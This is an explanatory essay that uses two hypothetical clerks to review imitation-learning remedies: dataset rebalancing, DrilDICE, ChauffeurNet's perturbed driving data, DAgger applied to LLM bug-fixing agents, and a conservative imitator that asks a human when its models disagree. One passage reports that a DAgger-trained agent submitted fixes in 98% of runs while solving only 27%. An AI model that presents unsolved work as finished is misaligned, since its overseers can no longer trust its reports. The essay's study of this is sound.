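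If Clerk A's referrals really are random, a simpler remedy is to reproduce them with a line of code that refers one ordinary request in 1,000 at random. The office needs only the rate, which it can estimate from the records or ask the clerk for.

The line of code would be a poor remedy if the office did not record what caused the referrals, such as the worried phone calls, because it would restore the overall rate but miss nearly all the requests that followed a call. Once the calls are recorded, the problem becomes one of a rare situation, and the imitator needs examples of that situation. Calls came before only 95 of 100,000 requests, so waiting for new ones would be slow. The office could instead ask the clerk which of the 100 old referrals and 1,000 randomly chosen approvals followed a call. Each sampled approval should then count about 100 times, because it stands for about 100 others.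 The 1,000 approvals will probably include none of the five that followed a call, so the imitator will learn to refer after every call instead of after 94.7% of them, which is a much smaller error than missing nearly all of them.

### Rebalancing common and rare situations

Clerk B's habit can be hard to learn even when the records contain examples of it. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, divide the demonstrator's situations into separate regions, each with its own kind of behaviour. They show that the loss in behaviour cloning is a weighted sum over these regions:

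loss = Σ ρ_i × (average mismatch in region i)

Here ρ_i is the share of the records in region i, and the mismatch is the forward KL between the demonstrator's and the imitator's policies in that region. For Clerk B, the two shares are 0.999 and 0.001. All of Clerk A's requests belong to one region, so there is nothing to rebalance.

If training ends with a total loss L, the mismatch in region i can be as large as L/ρ_i. If L is 0.001 nats and contradictory requests have a weight of 0.001, the mismatch on them can reach 1 nat, which means a referral probability of 37%. If the two regions have equal weight and training reaches the same total loss, the mismatch is at most 0.002 nats and the referral probability is at least 99.8%.

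Equal weighting doesn't help a policy that is too simple to represent both habits. Parekh and colleagues prove that for a policy with one adjustable parameter, behaviour cloning learns the average of the values that suit each region, weighted by ρ_i. If a value of 1 suits 90% of the records and −1 suits the other 10%, the policy learns 0.8. With equal weights it learns 0, which is wrong in both regions.

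Parekh and colleagues tested rebalancing on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. In the other, it had to open a drawer if a lamp was on and move a slider if the lamp was off. The demonstrations came from a trained policy. For the block task, the balanced set had 21 demonstrations for each position, while each unbalanced set had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. For the drawer and slider task, the balanced set had 15 demonstrations of each behaviour, while each unbalanced set had 10 of one and 20 of the other. They trained ten imitators on each set and ran each imitator 100 times. In all five comparisons, the imitators were significantly worse at the behaviour with fewer demonstrations.

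They then repeated the scarce demonstrations until every behaviour had an equal share. Success became comparable to that of imitators trained on balanced sets, except for blocks on the right, where it was significantly lower. A switch often obstructs the arm there, and they suggest the imitator needed more varied examples instead of copies of the same few. An office with only one contradictory invoice has the same problem, because copying it 1,000 times teaches the imitator nothing about other contradictions.

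Other methods choose the weights automatically. One of them, Remix, first trains an ordinary imitator on the unbalanced data, then gives more weight to any group of records on which a new imitator's loss is well above that of the first. In one test on the drawer and slider, Remix greatly improved the scarce behaviour but made the common one worse. When a third of the demonstrations were of poor quality, it lowered success on every behaviour, significantly in four cases out of five, because it gave the poor demonstrations too much weight.

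Parekh and colleagues therefore propose a different point of comparison, the lowest loss achievable on each group. Their method finds this loss by searching over weights for the whole data set, then trains an imitator to come equally close to it on every group. With 60 good and 30 poor demonstrations of the block task, the method gave 94% of the weight to the good ones, compared with 47% under Remix, and it succeeded significantly more often on two of the three positions. On the drawer and slider, the methods did not differ significantly.

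These tests are reassuring about small imbalances, but they provide little evidence about cases as rare as one request in 1,000, since even the scarcest behaviour made up 14% of the demonstrations. The last test also shows a danger for rare caution. The group that lost nearly all its weight consisted of poor demonstrations, but the method weights groups by their training loss, regardless of their importance, so a clerk's careful but hard-to-predict checks might lose their weight too. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in imitation is not always proportional to success, and that it would be better to balance how well the imitator performs each behaviour when it acts.

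Demonstrations can also be unbalanced because someone collected them in the wrong proportions. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, study data in which every action is the demonstrator's own but some situations appear too often, perhaps because one camera records more frequently than another. Their method, DrilDICE, works as follows:

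1. Train an imitator by behaviour cloning and measure its error in each recorded situation.
2. Find the mixture of situations in which that error would be largest. Consider only mixtures that some policy could actually bring about, and penalise those far from the data.
3. Train again, with each record weighted to match that mixture.

In one test of DrilDICE, the imitator had to find its way to a goal in a grid of four rooms, and the share of records from the third room was raised from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where the demonstrator scores 100, behaviour cloning averaged 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0. In the worst quarter of runs, they scored 55.3 and 80.2. However, a comparison method that favoured situations with *small* errors scored 94.2 on average and 76.8 in the worst quarter, so focusing on the worst case was not the main source of the gain.

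The evidence is stronger on simulated running and hopping tasks, where that comparison method did very badly. DrilDICE had the best average in 17 of the 18 tests with altered proportions, though each average came from only five repetitions. On a two-legged walking task with equal shares of typical and unusual situations, it scored 73.7, against 22.9 for behaviour cloning. But reweighting could not make up for missing situations. When most of the records for one running task came from late in each run, behaviour cloning scored 2.4 and DrilDICE 5.7.

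Seo and colleagues assume a deterministic demonstrator, which fits Clerk B but not Clerk A. Their second step would also do little for an office whose decisions don't affect which requests arrive. The mixture of requests there is the same under every policy, so the method could only return the records to their natural proportions, with contradictory documents back at 0.1%.

### Adding examples of situations the demonstrator seldom meets

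The direct remedy for an untrained situation is to have the demonstrator handle it. An office can search its archive for invoices that don't match their orders, or prepare some itself, and give them to Clerk B. At two minutes a request, 59 contradictory requests take the clerk about two hours. Waiting for 59 to arrive during normal work would take nearly 2,000 hours.

Like the rare-case test, the collection should include harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. The prepared requests should also vary. If they all name the same invented supplier, the imitator can learn to refer requests that name that supplier instead of comparing the totals. The office can also collect examples of only the kinds of trouble it thinks of.

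Engineers can sometimes generate the examples without asking the demonstrator again. In an early case, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this for *ChauffeurNet*, a driving system from Waymo. They had about 60 days of human driving, but the drivers rarely left the middle of the lane, and an imitator trained on these recordings could not recover when it drifted. So in some recordings they moved the car at the midpoint of its path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path from there back to where the driver had ended up. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the imitator would learn to correct a drift without learning to drift.

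In 20 simulated tests where the car approached a curve off-centre, the imitator trained on real driving never recovered. With the altered recordings, it recovered in the half of the tests that started at lower speeds. It recovered in all 20 only after Bansal and colleagues added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and reduced the influence of imitation. Altered recordings were also not enough for passing a parked car. The final version hit the car in 10% of tests, while every other version hit it about half the time.

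The final version drove far better than the plain imitator but predicted recorded human driving less accurately. An office that judged a remedy by its loss on old records could therefore reject one that works. The office should instead repeat the rare-case and own-run tests with requests it did not use for the repair.

Bansal and colleagues also dealt with a misleading clue, the car's own recent speed. An imitator that sees this speed can learn to use slowing down, rather than the stop sign, as its cue to stop, and then it will never begin to stop. They removed the car's past movements from half of the training examples so that the imitator had to rely on other clues. In simulation, the finished system stopped for stop signs and did not stop when the researchers removed the signs.

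Altered demonstrations suit driving because the right action can be worked out from the car's position. A car that has drifted should return to its lane. But an office that changes the total on an old invoice has to guess what the clerk would have done. A difference of $500 surely calls for a referral, but the clerk might overlook a rounding difference of one cent. If the office marks an invoice for referral when the clerk would have let it through, it trains the imitator to be more cautious than the clerk.

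### Asking about situations the imitator reaches

Nobody can prepare a case that nobody foresaw, such as the duplicate invoices that began to arrive when the imitator paid suppliers late. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, finds such cases by letting the imitator act and asking the demonstrator about whatever happens. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe the usual procedure:

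1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's records.
2. Run the task with both of them. At each step, carry out the demonstrator's action with probability β and the imitator's otherwise.
3. In every situation that arises, record what the demonstrator would do, whoever acted.
4. Add these records to the data and train the imitator again.
5. Lower β and repeat, so that the imitator gradually takes over.

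In the earlier fraud example, an imitator that approves every contradictory request receives an average of 37 such requests in a run of 1,000, and the clerk marks each one for referral. The clerk's own records contain about one per 1,000. DAgger therefore supplies the most examples of the situations that the imitator's mistakes make common. A single run may still contain none, so the office may need several runs.

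The imitator's mistakes have real consequences unless the office uses a simulation. Holding every payment until the clerk has answered would protect the office, but the fraudster would then never succeed and have no reason to keep trying, so the run would not reach the situations the office wants to learn about. DAgger also cannot help where one mistake leads to a dead end, as in the tasks Rajaraman and colleagues constructed.

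Asking the clerk what to do with each request offers little for Clerk A. The imitator's decisions do not change how often ordinary requests arrive, and 1,000 answers from the clerk contain one referral on average, just as 1,000 old records do. The answers may even be less reliable than the records, because a clerk who makes spot checks on a hunch may not have the same hunches when asked about each request in turn.

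Li and colleagues applied DAgger to language models that fix software bugs by searching files, editing code and running tests over many turns. The demonstrator had 30 billion parameters, and the imitators had 4 and 8 billion. They also tried a variant in which the imitator works alone up to a random point and the demonstrator then finishes the task. The table gives the share of 466 bugs that each version fixed.

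| Further training | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behaviour cloning on the demonstrator's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Imitator acts alone and matches the demonstrator's probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |
| Variant in which the demonstrator takes over | 24.5% | 27.3% |

On the smaller model, DAgger leads the next-best established method by 3.9 percentage points, or about 18 bugs. Chance could explain part of that, but the lead is similar on the larger model. With human demonstrators, DAgger's more important advantage is that it needs only their actions. The method in the third row needs the demonstrator's probability for every option, which a person can't supply.

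A second measurement is more direct evidence that DAgger reduces the effects of covariate shift. Li and colleagues let the smaller imitators act and used reverse KL to measure how far their choices diverged from the demonstrator's in the situations the imitators reached. With behaviour cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 but rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

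Neither result shows whether the imitators kept any caution. The test counts a run without a submitted fix as a failure, even if stopping was the sensible choice. The smaller model submitted a fix in 52% of runs before training and in 98% after DAgger, although only 27% of its runs solved the problem. The study also has no figures for human time, because the demonstrator was a model that could answer at every turn. A clerk who answered at every turn in a run of 1,000 requests would need about 33 hours.

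Asking only when the imitator is unsure can save that time. An early method, EnsembleDAgger (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), trains several neural networks and treats disagreement between them as doubt. The imitator acts only if the networks' actions vary by less than one threshold and their average is within another threshold of the demonstrator's action. Checking the second condition requires the demonstrator's answer, but the first can be used alone. Menda and colleagues report that the method was safer and learned better than other versions of DAgger on a simulated pendulum and a running task.

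They assume that the demonstrator avoids danger, so an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be dangerous. That describes Clerk B reasonably well. But the networks can agree and all be wrong. If ten networks train on the same records, and those records contain no contradictory documents, all ten may confidently approve such documents.

Menda and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator mostly does one thing in each situation. If ten networks have learned Clerk A's rate perfectly, they all give a referral a probability of 0.001. Their doubt is low because their predictions match, which does not mean that the usual action is always right.

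### An imitator that asks when plausible explanations disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a mathematical guarantee for a method that also asks when it is in doubt. Most theory assumes that a task can restart after a mistake, whereas theirs allows a single run that never resets. The imitator starts with a list of possible policies for the demonstrator, called models here, each with a prior weight. At every step it does the following:

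1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. A model gains weight if it gave those actions a high probability.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.
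4. Add up these probabilities. If the models disagree, the total is less than 1. Ask the demonstrator to choose the action with the probability that is left over.

Because of the third step, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true model is among those it keeps. If it asks the demonstrator with probability θ, the answers add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability of that action. The total probability of any action is then at most (1 + θ) times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

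Cohen and colleagues turn this into a bound on unwanted events over t steps. Let p be the probability of an event B when the demonstrator acts throughout, w the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of actions. Let E mean that the imitator never discards the true model. Then

P(B and E) ≤ t²s ÷ [ln(t²s ÷ 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) ÷ 3p^(1/3))]³

where s = |A|(24/w + 12)/α³. As p approaches zero, so does the bound, though very slowly. The result rests on two assumptions:

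- The true policy is on the imitator's list.
- Neither the surroundings nor the demonstrator react to *who* chose an action, only to the action itself. A fraudster who can tell when the imitator is in charge would violate this.

They also prove that the imitator discards the true model with probability at most α/w, and that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most s. The second bound lets the imitator keep asking forever, but only less and less often.

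Their demonstration simulates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. The agent decides at random whether each restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star, with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depend on the client. There are 3^12, or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits if the choices so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant at three steps in eight, so the imitator asked at about 4% of the steps that required a choice.

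This is a good test of whether an imitator keeps the right proportions, but none of the probabilities was close to 0.001. The list also included the true policy by design, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

### The conservative imitator and the two clerks

The equations give opposite results for the two clerks. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, use two equally weighted models for each clerk and set α to 0.01.

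For Clerk B, suppose one model refers every contradictory request and the other approves every one. The lowest probability either model gives to a referral is 0, and the same is true of an approval, so the imitator is certain to ask Clerk B about the first contradictory request. Clerk B refers it, which rules out the second model. After this one question, the imitator refers every contradictory request without asking, so the clerk's caution is preserved.

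For Clerk A, suppose one model never refers ordinary requests and the other refers 0.1% of them. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 0 for a referral and 0.999 for an approval. The imitator therefore approves 99.9% of requests, never refers one by itself, and asks Clerk A about the remaining 0.1%. Clerk A refers one in 1,000 of those, so the overall referral rate is one in a million.

This lasts until the clerk refers a request that the imitator asked about, which rules out the first model. On average, that takes 1,000 questions, or a million requests. The imitator then refers 0.1% of requests and stops asking. There is also a 1% chance that the clerk's first 4,600 or so answers are all approvals, which makes the true model look so unlikely that the imitator discards it and never refers or asks again. If the office's starting records had included even one referral, the first model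 would never have been plausible.

With other models the loss is smaller but follows the same pattern. If the plausible rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the imitator refers about 0.05% of requests, a retention ratio of 0.5. It underestimates the probability of every action on which the models disagree, including referrals. Cohen and colleagues note that the demonstrator may cause some events that the imitator never would, but not the other way round. An office is therefore protected from strange new behaviour but can still lose a rare good habit such as referral.

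The theorems are consistent with these results but far too loose to predict them. They bound the risk of discarding the true model at α/w, or 2%, and the calculated risk for Clerk A is 1%. The limit s on the sum of θ³ is 2 × (48 + 12) ÷ 0.01³, or 120 million. Clerk B's single question adds 1 to the sum. Each of Clerk A's requests adds 0.001³, so even 4.6 million requests add less than 0.005.

The event bound is no more informative about Clerk A. The chance of referring nothing in 10,000 requests is about 0.005% for Clerk A and 99% for the conservative imitator. The theorem permits this gap because its upper limit on the probability of that event is about 260 billion, and any limit above 1 rules nothing out. The bound is informative about Clerk B, who never approves contradictory documents. Here p is zero, so the imitator never approves them either unless it discards the true model.

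The office can make the method work for Clerk A by sending the imitator's questions to the supervisor. Each question then serves as a referral, and in the first example the supervisor sees 0.1% of requests, just as before. The imitator asks only while the models disagree, but once the wrong model is gone, it makes the referrals itself. If the clerk answers the questions instead, someone still looks at each of these requests a second time, but the supervisor no longer checks them.

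### Costs and failures

The remedies differ greatly in how much of the demonstrator's time they take. The estimates in the table assume two minutes per request.

| Loss | Remedy | Clerk's time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A's rate is right but the imitator never refers | Sample the decision to refer | None | Also repeats any referrals that were mistakes |
| Too few records of Clerk A | Train with log loss on 100,000 requests | 3,333 hours, but only ordinary work | Misses a cause that nobody recorded |
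| Contradictory documents are absent from the records | Collect 59 examples | 2 hours | Leaves out kinds of trouble that nobody thought of |
| The imitator's own mistakes lead to unfamiliar requests | DAgger | 33 hours per run of 1,000 requests | The run may not reach the trouble |
| The office can't say which requests are unfamiliar | Ask when models disagree | 16 hours for 487 questions | The models may agree and be wrong, or understate a rare action |

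The last estimate uses the number of questions from the travel agent, so an office should treat it as a rough guess. A list of everything a real clerk might do would be much longer and would probably need more questions.

If a clerk both makes spot checks and refers contradictory documents, the office needs two remedies and should restore the spot checks first. They are easier to restore, and in the earlier example an imitator without them faced long-standing errors in the supplier files about 150 times as often as the clerk did. If the office runs DAgger before restoring the spot checks, the clerk will spend hours answering questions about trouble that one random check in 1,000 requests would mostly have prevented. The office still has to teach the imitator to refer contradictory documents afterwards, because even the clerk's checks would miss a few of those errors.
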